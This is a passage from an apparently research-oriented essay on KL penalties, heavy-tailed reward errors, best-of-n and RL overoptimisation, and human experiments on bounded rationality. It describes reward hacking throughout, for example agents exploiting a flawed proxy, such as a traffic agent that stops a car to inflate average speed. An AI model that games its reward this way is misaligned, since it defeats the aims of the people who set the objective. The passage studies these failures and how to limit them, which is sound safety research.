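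Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy, a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns. If one model gives the extreme trade a probability of 0.001 and another gives it zero, the pessimistic imitator gives it zero, and the KL penalty for taking it becomes infinite. The imitator's probabilities may then sum to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the person. The guarantee requires the person's true behaviour to be among the models considered, and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. The agent also has to interrupt someone when its models disagree, although this happens less often over time.

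### When rare errors can be very large

Even with a perfectly trusted default, a KL penalty can fail if the utility function occasionally makes enormous errors. The penalty limits how often an agent can produce an event that is rare under the default, but not how large the event's apparent utility can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that an agent can exploit this if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

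Their construction raises the probability of outcomes with apparent utility above some large value t to c/t. This adds at least roughly c to the average apparent utility, because c/t times t is c. As t grows, the agent has to produce these outcomes less often, and under heavy tails the divergence shrinks to zero. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 when the error follows a power law that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an exponential distribution with mean 1, or a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

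| Errors under the default | 1% chance of exceeding 1,000 (nats) | 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

Each policy in the table gains at least 10 units of apparent utility, all of it from error. When the errors follow a power law, the agent incurs almost no penalty for this gain. In that case, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β above zero, so no finite penalty per nat is strong enough to prevent such gains.

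Light tails can give the opposite result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty eventually raises true utility without limit. An agent then does better as its caution wears off. But they think independence probably fails in practice. In their example, errors occur only when true utility is within 1 of its average. Very high apparent utility then comes almost entirely from the errors, and true utility stays at about 1 or below however hard the agent optimises.

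Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might avoid the heavy-tailed failure. The policies in their proof are not the only ones that score very well, and training might find others that also raise true utility. They consider the failure more likely when a developer caps the divergence or keeps it near a target by adjusting the penalty. They examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats.

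Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the failure, but it creates a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, but an agent with a capped reward has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A cap could lead the trading program in this example to ignore the crash even if the utility function had included it.

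In a follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, a measure of distance that penalises large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2 it is ln Σ p(x)²/p0(x). For the two power-law policies in the table, this is 11.5 and 18.4 nats instead of 0.15 and 0.0003, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also caps the gain in apparent reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. Power laws fall outside that class, but in the power-law example an order-2 limit still caps that gain because the errors have finite variance.

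Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model by raising the reward scores to powers as high as 10, which kept the ranking of answers but made extreme scores far more influential. The relationship between the training reward and a stronger reward model's scores became erratic under a KL penalty and was steadier under higher-order Rényi penalties. They created the heavy tails on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary reward models have them. They also report that Rényi penalties worked better than KL against attacks that directly exploit a reward model's weaknesses. However, limiting apparent reward doesn't guarantee that true utility rises.

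Another response is to make the reward itself cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward needed no KL penalty, whereas one trained on the ordinary reward did much worse without it. More search by such an agent is harmless only as long as the reward remains pessimistic for whatever the search finds.

The better an agent can search, the sooner heavy-tailed errors cause trouble. Under the power law, an outcome above 1,000 has a default probability of one in a billion, so an agent that draws candidates at random needs a billion draws on average to find one. A weaker agent with the same penalty would seem safe only because it never finds the outcomes that the penalty fails to discourage.

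## Experiments on people with more or less capacity to think

Psychologists can vary how long people have to think and measure how far their choices move from habit. It can be proven mathematically that a higher β never moves an agent closer to its default. The proof doesn't show whether more time to think raises β, as it should if caution comes from the cost of thinking, or by how much.

### Reading β from choices

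Researchers can't observe a person's β directly, so they infer it from how often the person makes each choice. Suppose someone presses the left button 80% of the time out of habit, but the right button is the correct one. With one second to think, they press the right button half the time, and with four seconds they press it 80% of the time. Their habitual odds of pressing right are 1 to 4, so one second of thought multiplies those odds by 4 and four seconds multiply them by 16. In the formula for the best policy, the logarithm of that multiplier is β times the utility gap between the buttons. Since ln 16 is twice ln 4, β is twice as large with four seconds to think as with one.

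From choices alone, researchers can estimate only the product of β and the utility gap, so a person who thinks harder looks the same as one who cares more about being right. They can still compare β across conditions if the utility gap stays constant, which is most plausible when they vary how long the same person has to think about the same task.

### Puzzles under time pressure

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people logic puzzles disguised as patterns of black and white circles. Participants had to colour three circles, and only one of the eight possible combinations solved each puzzle. They each did 90 ten-second practice trials, then 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Like the interrupted agent in the cost reading, they didn't know in advance how long a trial would last, so they couldn't plan for a short one.

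Ortega and Stocker set each person's default to how often that person gave each answer across all puzzles and durations. They then fitted utilities that depended only on the puzzle and a β that depended only on the duration. Each person's data contain 105 independent frequencies, which the model has to reproduce with 37 fitted numbers and the default, so the test is fairly demanding. The average mismatch was 0.035 bits. A rival model without a default, in which people short of time choose evenly among the answers, had a significantly larger mismatch of 0.050 bits. The comparison slightly favours the model with a default, because the default comes from the same data, but it suggests that hurried people drift towards their usual answers rather than towards random guessing.

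β rose with the time allowed, roughly in line with its logarithm, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount to β. Ortega and Braun derive a different relationship for diffusion models, in which a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a set bound. There β is proportional to the decision time. The difference matters for how quickly caution wears off. If doubling the time raises β from 1 to 2, an agent that follows the proportional rule reaches β = 10 with ten times the original time, while one that follows the logarithmic rule needs 512 times as much. Three durations within a factor of four are too few to show which rule would hold for much longer times.

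The estimates for the shortest trials may reflect more than a lack of thought. A participant with 1.25 seconds might work out the answer but fail to enter all three colours. Ortega and Stocker assume that such effects were negligible.

### Falling back on a common action

Several later experiments use a framework called policy compression. A person sees a situation, such as a picture, and chooses an action. The framework measures how much thinking their policy takes by its "policy complexity", the KL divergence between their choices in each situation and their choices overall, averaged over situations. Policy complexity is zero for someone who presses the same key for every picture, and ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for someone who uses a different key for each of three equally common pictures. The default here is the person's own overall mix of actions, so it changes as they learn, unlike the fixed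 default in the trap example.

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested 200 people on tasks with three pictures and three keys. In one task, the same key was correct for two of the pictures, and participants had either one or two seconds to respond. The shorter limit reduced policy complexity by an average of half the standard deviation of the individual changes (an effect size of 0.50). Rewards fell by a similar amount.

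The kinds of error people made are more informative than the size of the drop. Under the shorter limit, people wrongly pressed the common key more often when they saw the third picture. Their errors on the other two pictures, where the tempting wrong key was less common, did not measurably increase. General carelessness should have increased both kinds of error.

The evidence on memory load is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed data from 40 people who had to remember different numbers of pictures. People were biased towards the common action however many pictures they had to remember, and the bias increased slightly but unevenly with the number of pictures. The original experiment was not designed to test whether memory load affects this bias.

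*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) reports a closer test of caution, because one of the available actions was safe. Seventy-five people saw six pictures and could press seven keys. Each picture had one correct key, which earned 1 point, and five wrong ones, which lost 0.18. The seventh key always earned 0.2. Guessing among the first six keys earns about 0.02 on average, so a person with no idea of the answer should press the safe key. Another key has a higher expected score only if the person is more than 32% sure that it is correct.

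The deadline was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. With longer deadlines, people pressed the safe key less often, used more complex policies and earned more (p < 10⁻¹⁷ for each). Liu and Gershman excluded 26 of the 101 people they recruited for missing too many deadlines, so the sample consists of people who cope fairly well with time pressure.

Here, the cost reading and the robustness reading both predict the move away from the safe key. Extra time makes a person surer of the correct key, so someone guarding against error has less need for the safe one. An experimenter could separate the two readings by making a key's payoff depend on something that no amount of thought would reveal. If people still moved away from the safe key as they gained time, the cost reading would explain their choices better.

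### Choosing how long to think

A person's policy complexity may reflect the most they can manage or only the effort they choose to make, and Lai and Gershman's experiment couldn't distinguish the two. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, addressed this by varying how much people lost by thinking for another second. They had 198 people make decisions in three-minute blocks, with a wait of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds between decisions.

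A made-up example shows why the wait matters. Suppose a quick response takes 0.4 seconds and is right 55% of the time, while a slower one takes 0.7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. Feedback adds 0.3 seconds to each. With no wait, quick responses earn 0.79 rewards per second and slow ones 0.70. With a two-second wait, quick responses earn 0.20 and slow ones 0.23. Thinking longer is worthwhile only when it takes up a small share of the total time.

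As predicted, participants with longer waits responded more slowly, used more complex policies and relied less on the common key where it was the wrong one. If a fixed cap had been the only limit on their thinking, a longer wait should have made no difference. The result suggests that people treat thinking as costly, and think less than they could when the cost is high. But a longer wait also gives people a rest, which might itself improve their choices.

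Liu and colleagues also found that response times rose linearly with policy complexity. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, by Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), gives a rough idea of how much time each extra unit of information takes. Ten people used a robotic handle to reach for one of four overlapping targets. The researchers limited the time before the movement began and allowed 300 milliseconds for the movement itself. When people took 202 milliseconds on average to start, their final positions carried 1.56 bits (1.08 nats) of information about the target. When they took 154 milliseconds, their final positions carried 1.42 bits (0.98 nats). The extra 48 milliseconds therefore added information at about 3 bits per second, or half a second per nat.

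A constant time per nat fits an objective that penalises each nat better than it fits a search by repeated draws, where each further nat multiplies the number of draws. But the range of information is less than two bits, and Schach and colleagues expect time to rise linearly with information only in special cases or before the information approaches its maximum. The tasks also mostly involve recalling or carrying out practised responses, and the time this takes may follow a different pattern from the time taken to solve a new problem.

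Schach and colleagues could estimate β only as a range, because the formula gives an exact value only for someone who does as well as possible with the information they use, and people fell slightly short of that. They therefore used the β values of the nearest optimal performers. When the researchers made one target more likely than the others, people used only about 1.0 to 1.1 bits of information and hit the target about as often as before, with no significant change in β. This result is expected if β depends on the person and the time available, but with ten participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

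### When extra time goes unused

People sometimes gain nothing from more time. In the reaching task, participants with a limit of 300 milliseconds started moving after about 200 milliseconds on average, and looser limits didn't help them. They were already using 1.56 bits, and the best possible performance required only about 1.7, so more planning could have helped only a little.

Lai and Gershman found that some habits persisted even when people had two seconds to respond. In one task, two of the three pictures each had two correct keys that always earned the reward. People preferred the key that was also correct for the third picture. This habit lost them no reward, so it would have made sense even with plenty of time. In another task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made a mistake on a rarer picture, they tended to press the common picture's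 key, although the other wrong key was no worse. The effect was small, but it shows that two seconds did not always remove the influence of the default in a task with only three pictures.

A person may also be unable to make use of extra time. Ortega and Stocker's test included a puzzle that was missing from the practice trials. It was the most common practice puzzle with its colours reversed, yet participants showed no consistent preference for the correct answer. Multiplying a utility of zero by a larger β still gives zero, so extra time doesn't help someone who hasn't learned which answer is better. The evidence is thin, because each person saw this puzzle only 15 times. Ortega and Stocker also added one imaginary choice of each answer to every combination of puzzle and duration. For this puzzle, that meant eight imaginary choices and about five real ones at each duration, which pulls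 the estimates towards equal preferences.

### Sharper choices without more weight on reward

Policy complexity is zero both for someone who always presses one key and for someone who picks among four keys at random, regardless of the picture shown. In *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026) doubt that these policies are equally easy, citing evidence that people respond more slowly when several actions remain likely. Lai and Gershman had already added a separate term for this uncertainty when they predicted response times.

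The paper, from June 2026, adds the uncertainty to the cost itself. The new term is η times the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the person's action remains once the situation is known. η is at least 0 and less than 1. The best policy is then proportional to

exp{[βU(x) + ln p0(x)] / (1 − η)}

Raising η strengthens the influence of reward and habit by the same factor, so a person's choices become more decisive but the balance between the two stays the same.

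A researcher who fits the original formula assumes that η is zero, and so attributes the extra decisiveness to β. For example, if a person chooses between two actions whose utilities differ by 1, with β = 2 and η = 0.5, the estimate of β depends on how often the person takes the better action by habit.

| Habitual chance of the better action | Actual chance of choosing it | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
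| 20% | 77% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 98% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 5.4 |

The true β is 2 in every row, so an increase in the estimated β under a longer time limit could come partly from a change in η. Researchers could check for this by estimating β separately for cases where habit favours the right answer and cases where it favours the wrong one, since the two estimates should agree if η is zero. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet fitted their model to human data. They expect this to be difficult because the added term removes the guarantee that the usual algorithm finds the best policy.

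More decisive choices can also be more cautious. Setting η to 0.5 makes the agent favour the more likely action more strongly. In the trap example at β = 1, the ordinary action is more likely, so this change lowers the chance of the extreme action from 0.6% to 0.006%. At β = 10 the extreme action is more likely, so the same η makes the agent even more certain to take it.

### Larger capacities and paying for them

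For any one task, the longest of these time limits was at most four times the shortest. If the cost of running an AI model falls threefold each year, it falls fourfold in about 15 months. Ortega and Stocker's fitted model predicts that most of their participants would choose perfectly with unlimited time, but that extrapolates well beyond the five seconds they tested. A longer deadline also gives a person more time with the same brain and memory, which may differ from having a more powerful brain.

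The experiments didn't let people buy capacity either. Liu and colleagues showed that people think more when the cost of thinking is lower, but not that they would pay to lower it. An experimenter could test this by selling participants extra seconds for part of their bonus. According to the theory, each person should pay at most what the extra seconds add to their net value. People might pay more, though. Lai and Gershman cite evidence that people sometimes prefer complex policies in games without an explicit reward, perhaps because these policies give them control.

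None of the tasks contained a trap like the extreme action. Participants were scored on the same rewards they had learned to pursue, so they generally earned more when extra time led them to rely less on habit.

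## Experiments on language models given more compute

The people in these tasks pursued the rewards that counted, so more time to think generally helped them. Language-model researchers have studied a less favourable case, in which a system searches for answers that score well on an imperfect measure. They increase the amount of search and check whether the answers actually improve.

The imperfect measure is usually a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Because asking people to judge every answer is expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in their place and treats its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The researchers train a second reward model on the first one's preferences, and its score is the proxy reward. The system picks answers by their proxy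 reward, and the researchers record the gold reward. The proxy reward corresponds to the apparent utilities in the trap example, and the gold reward to the true utilities.

The researcher decides how much the system searches and how strong any penalty is, and the model loses nothing by searching longer. These experiments can therefore show the effect of more search when the penalty is absent, fixed or adjusted, but not whether an agent that stays near its default is saving effort or guarding against error.

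### More samples at inference

Inference is the stage at which a trained model produces answers, and best-of-n is the simplest way to use more compute there. Gao and colleagues found that as n grows, the gold reward first rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. They fitted the gold reward with

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence (they used the usual best-of-n formula, which is an upper bound), and a and b depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results of a run of up to 60,000. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If it peaked at 32 draws (2.5 nats), for example, the whole gain would be gone by about 60,000 draws (10 nats).

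Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, attribute the fall to answers the default rarely gives. A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about rare answers. Let ε² be its average squared error over answers drawn from the default. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as the default does, so the average squared error over the answers it picks is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. With 100 draws the average error is at most 0.1. With 10,000 draws the limit is 1, which the error could never exceed anyway.

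More draws also make it likelier that a really good answer is among the candidates. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

RC/n + ε√n

Here R is the highest possible reward, and C measures how well the default covers the comparison policy's answers. C is how many times likelier those answers are, on average, under the comparison policy than under the default. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. With the best choice of n, the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), while the theoretical limit for any method is of order ε. At ε = 0.001, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall does grow with √n, so the second term is not just a loose bound. But these are worst cases, and best-of-n can do much better when the reward model's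 errors don't favour bad answers.

### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-n

In best-of-n, the number n sets both how much the system searches and how far it can move from its default. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method, which they call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, half the average of (p/p0 − 1)² under the default. The best policy is then

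p(x) = p0(x) max{0, (r(x) − λ)/s}

where r is the proxy reward, s is the strength of the penalty and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under a KL penalty, the factor that multiplies an answer's default probability grows exponentially with its reward. Here it grows only in a straight line, and answers that score below λ get no probability at all. The penalty suits the problem because a limit on the χ² divergence, together with ε, also limits the average error under the new policy.

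To apply the method, the system draws n answers and uses them to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to max{0, r(x) − λ}, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the default.

In the trap example with s = 0.1, λ is 0.01. The good action becomes 9.9 times as likely as under the default, reaching 98%, and the extreme action becomes 19.9 times as likely, reaching 2%. The system needs about 20 draws on average to accept one. Thousands more draws would make its estimate of λ more precise but leave the chance of the extreme action at 2%, whereas choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws selects the extreme action 63% of the time. The extreme action is so harmful that even a 2% chance of it lowers the true expected utility to −0.015, slightly worse than the default's 0.05. This happens because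 the method limits how much the agent relies on high scores without identifying which of them are wrong.

For a fixed s, once n is large enough (of order R/s, up to a logarithmic factor), the shortfall is at most of order

ε√C + sC + ε²/s

Because the guaranteed level doesn't depend on n, further draws can't push performance below it. Huang and colleagues call this property "scaling-monotonic", which slightly overstates what they prove. As they point out, a system that starts above the guaranteed level may still get worse as n grows.

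The guarantee also depends on someone holding s fixed. The best value of s is about ε/√C, which reduces the shortfall to the order of ε, but a developer may know neither ε nor C. A smaller s weakens the penalty and requires more draws, which developers can better afford as compute gets cheaper. But the term ε²/s grows as s shrinks, so lowering s with each drop in price would bring the erosion back.

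Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems, and college questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and resampled from these. The table shows how much accuracy on the school mathematics problems changed for one language model, Mistral-7B, compared with using no search.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic method |
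|---|---|---|
| OASST (the smallest) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (the largest) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The standard errors are about 2 points. With the smallest reward model, searching through 8,192 answers was worse than not searching, but with the largest, the search scored ten points higher than the pessimistic method. The pattern was the same for Phi-3-Mini, another language model, but the effects were smaller. It lost 5.6% under best-of-n with the smallest reward model and gained a statistically insignificant 0.9% under the pessimistic method. Many of the differences on the other tasks are within the margin of error.

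The comparison also gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers picked its best penalty strength but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen. They suspect this is because answers are scored only as right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. The accuracy curves are stronger evidence, because at a fixed penalty strength the pessimistic method hardly ever lost accuracy as the number of draws increased, whereas best-of-n eventually did when the reward model was poor.

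### Finding the peak

A developer could also keep best-of-n and look for the n at which quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that would make this easier. They claim that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as search grows, so it could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

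They state this theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, and the bottom 90% are worthless, the next 9.9% are good, almost all of the rest are worthless, and the top one in a million are good. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 10% of the time with one draw, 90% with 100 draws, 1% with 10,000 and almost always with ten million. Quality changes direction twice as draws increase, which the theorem rules out. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is often plausible, but a developer who has tested a system only up to 10,000 draws can't use the theorem to rule out another change by ten million.

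The paper's method for finding the peak also works on soft best-of-n, in which the system draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). With β fixed, more draws bring this policy closer to the KL-penalised policy at that β, so its divergence from the default levels off. Another variant draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores are evenly spread, this variant's divergence from the default is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

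Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. When the proxy was misleading for the top 5%, a well-chosen β raised the true reward by 10% over plain best-of-n, from about 50 draws onward. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without errors in the labels. Their method found the peak when the true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the default policy was best.

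To calibrate the method, the developer needs a sample of true rewards, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every answer. The developer adjusts the penalty in response to evidence about the proxy, as they should under the robustness reading, and has no reason to change it just because it becomes easier to draw more answers.

### How much departure the feedback supports

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful distance from the default depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers and can move K nats from its default. On average it can gain at most

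σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K comes from an inequality that caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The cap is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The system has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

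Once K exceeds about ln(2pM), moving further from the default can't raise this limit but can still exploit the proxy's errors, so having ten times as much compute with the same feedback doesn't justify moving further. Each additional useful nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, the same factor as for draws in best-of-n, so a developer who wants to use a longer search safely should increase comparisons roughly in proportion to draws.

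To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A fixed language model supplied up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly in proportion to √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Such growth is very slow, since multiplying M by 500 raises √ln M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse, but for the smallest reward model ln M fits about as well as √ln M, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

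These fits only describe how high the gold reward gets, so the advice about how many nats to allow still rests mainly on the theory. The gold standard was also another model. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with reinforcement learning to future work.

### More steps of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model, so each step starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, while doubling the draws in best-of-n adds at most 0.69 nats to its upper bound.

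For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted the gold reward was

R = d(a − b ln d)

This curve returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance d at which it peaks. Since d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, a developer who trained about 2.7 times as long as was best would lose the whole gain. In the best-of-n example above, losing the whole gain took almost 1,900 times as many draws. These are extrapolations from fitted curves, but they suggest that extra training can move behavior away from the default much faster than extra sampling can.

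Reinforcement learning also needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its gold reward began to fall at a larger divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods such as these, because a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward.

Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result suggests that a fixed penalty can keep further training steps from moving the model, but doesn't make the distance it has already moved any safer.

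*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Fresh feedback may let training go further before quality falls. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who trains a new reward model in each of k rounds. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the gold reward at distance d rises by bd ln k, so it peaks at k times the original distance. They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

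### Staying close without a penalty

A model can also stay near its default when nothing penalises it for moving away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no explicit KL penalty.

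At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the models closer to where they started. It also left their older skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill at the expense of the old ones. The divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task. (Shenfeld and colleagues define this divergence in the opposite direction from the KL penalty, averaging over the starting model's probabilities.)

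Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, making the correct ones more likely, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from elsewhere, which may be far from anything it would have produced. In the image task, many labellings counted as correct, so the researchers could calculate which was closest to the starting model. Supervised training on that labelling caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the view that distance from the starting model matters more than the training method.

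This closeness differs from caution because it doesn't lower the model's reward. Suppose the reward in the trap example is pass or fail, and both the good and the extreme action pass. The always-passing policy nearest the default takes the good action 99% of the time and the extreme action 1%, as the quantilizer does at q = 0.1. Once a model reaches this policy, which is 2.3 nats from the default, more training can't raise its score. If the extreme action instead earns a reward of 2 and the good one 1, further training keeps raising the score until the model takes the extreme action every time. Reinforcement learning tends to find the solution nearest the default when several are equally good, but this tendency doesn't make it favor a nearer solution with a lower score.

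So neither reading of the KL penalty is needed to explain why these models stayed close. An agent found near its default might be there because of how it learned.

### Larger models

If capability alone wore caution away, larger models should exploit a flawed reward more than smaller ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found this in five of nine cases with reinforcement-learning agents that were not language models. They wrote a flawed reward function for each case, using simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In those five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of them the agents' behaviour changed abruptly.

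In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the agent earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before it joined, so the cars already on the motorway kept their speed and the average rose. The stopped car never finished its journey, and the average journey became much longer. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this.

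Pan and colleagues saw similar effects when they increased capability in other ways. In the Atari game, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. But larger networks sometimes helped. When the Atari agents earned reward for surviving as long as possible with little shooting, larger ones generally flew better and scored more points, which was the true aim.

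Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one did not over-optimise more. Both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger model gained less from the training because it was better to begin with. It had also moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps. This counts against the simple claim that more capable models move away from their defaults faster.

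Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger model may imitate human demonstrations better, which would give it a better default without a stronger search. The evidence covers only two model sizes, both from the GPT-3 family and far less capable than current models. They also warn that these models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

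The 2024 paper on direct alignment also reports that larger models relied less than smaller ones on simple features such as answer length. When people prefer longer answers on average, a model can learn to write at length whether or not the extra words help. The larger, more capable models over-optimised less in this respect.

These results probably differ from Pan and colleagues' because the larger agents in that work found strategies, such as stopping the car, that the proxy rewarded and the smaller agents missed. Making a language model larger also improves its ordinary answers, and may not help it find answers that the reward model overrates. If so, whether caution wears off with size depends on how much of the added capability improves the default answers and how much improves the search for alternatives.

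Developers can also put the extra compute into the reward model. Gao and colleagues varied its size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy's size and the amount of feedback fixed. As the reward model grew, b shrank, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Giving both the search and the reward model more compute may therefore let a system move further from its default before its answers get worse.

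## What developers and deployed agents have done

Developers who train language models for public use face the same choices as these researchers, usually with far more compute, and some publish their settings. They usually write the weight on the KL penalty as β, but it corresponds to 1/β in the notation used so far, so I call it the KL coefficient. It is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so a smaller coefficient means a weaker penalty.

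### The penalty in published training runs

Most of these developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Besides the KL penalty, GRPO uses clipping to limit how much a single update can change the model. Clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so thousands of small updates can still take the model far from where it started.

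The Chinese company DeepSeek used a coefficient of only 0.001 for R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without first imitating worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that training measured rewards in standard deviations from the group's average. With that coefficient, an answer one standard deviation above average would justify a divergence of up to 1,000 nats from the reference model. But a language model's answers are long, and a difference of 0.1 nats per token (a word or word fragment) adds up to 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens. Even a very small coefficient can therefore eventually limit this divergence.

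Other developers dropped the KL penalty. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out of the training objective, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in this. The French company Mistral also dropped the penalty in *Magistral* (2025), saying that the model moves far from the reference model under GRPO anyway, and that the penalty doesn't justify the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model.

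The first reason is weaker than it looks, because if a model moves far away despite the penalty, a developer who wants to keep it close can raise the coefficient. Mistral did not do this, and it also loosened the clipping so that the model could explore rare but potentially useful reasoning steps.

Mistral's second reason is the cost of the compute that the penalty itself uses, because the reference model has to process every answer too. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also lists savings in memory and computation as a benefit of doing without a reference model. Cheaper hardware should therefore make the penalty easier to afford, although the reference model takes up roughly the same share of a large training run as of a small one.

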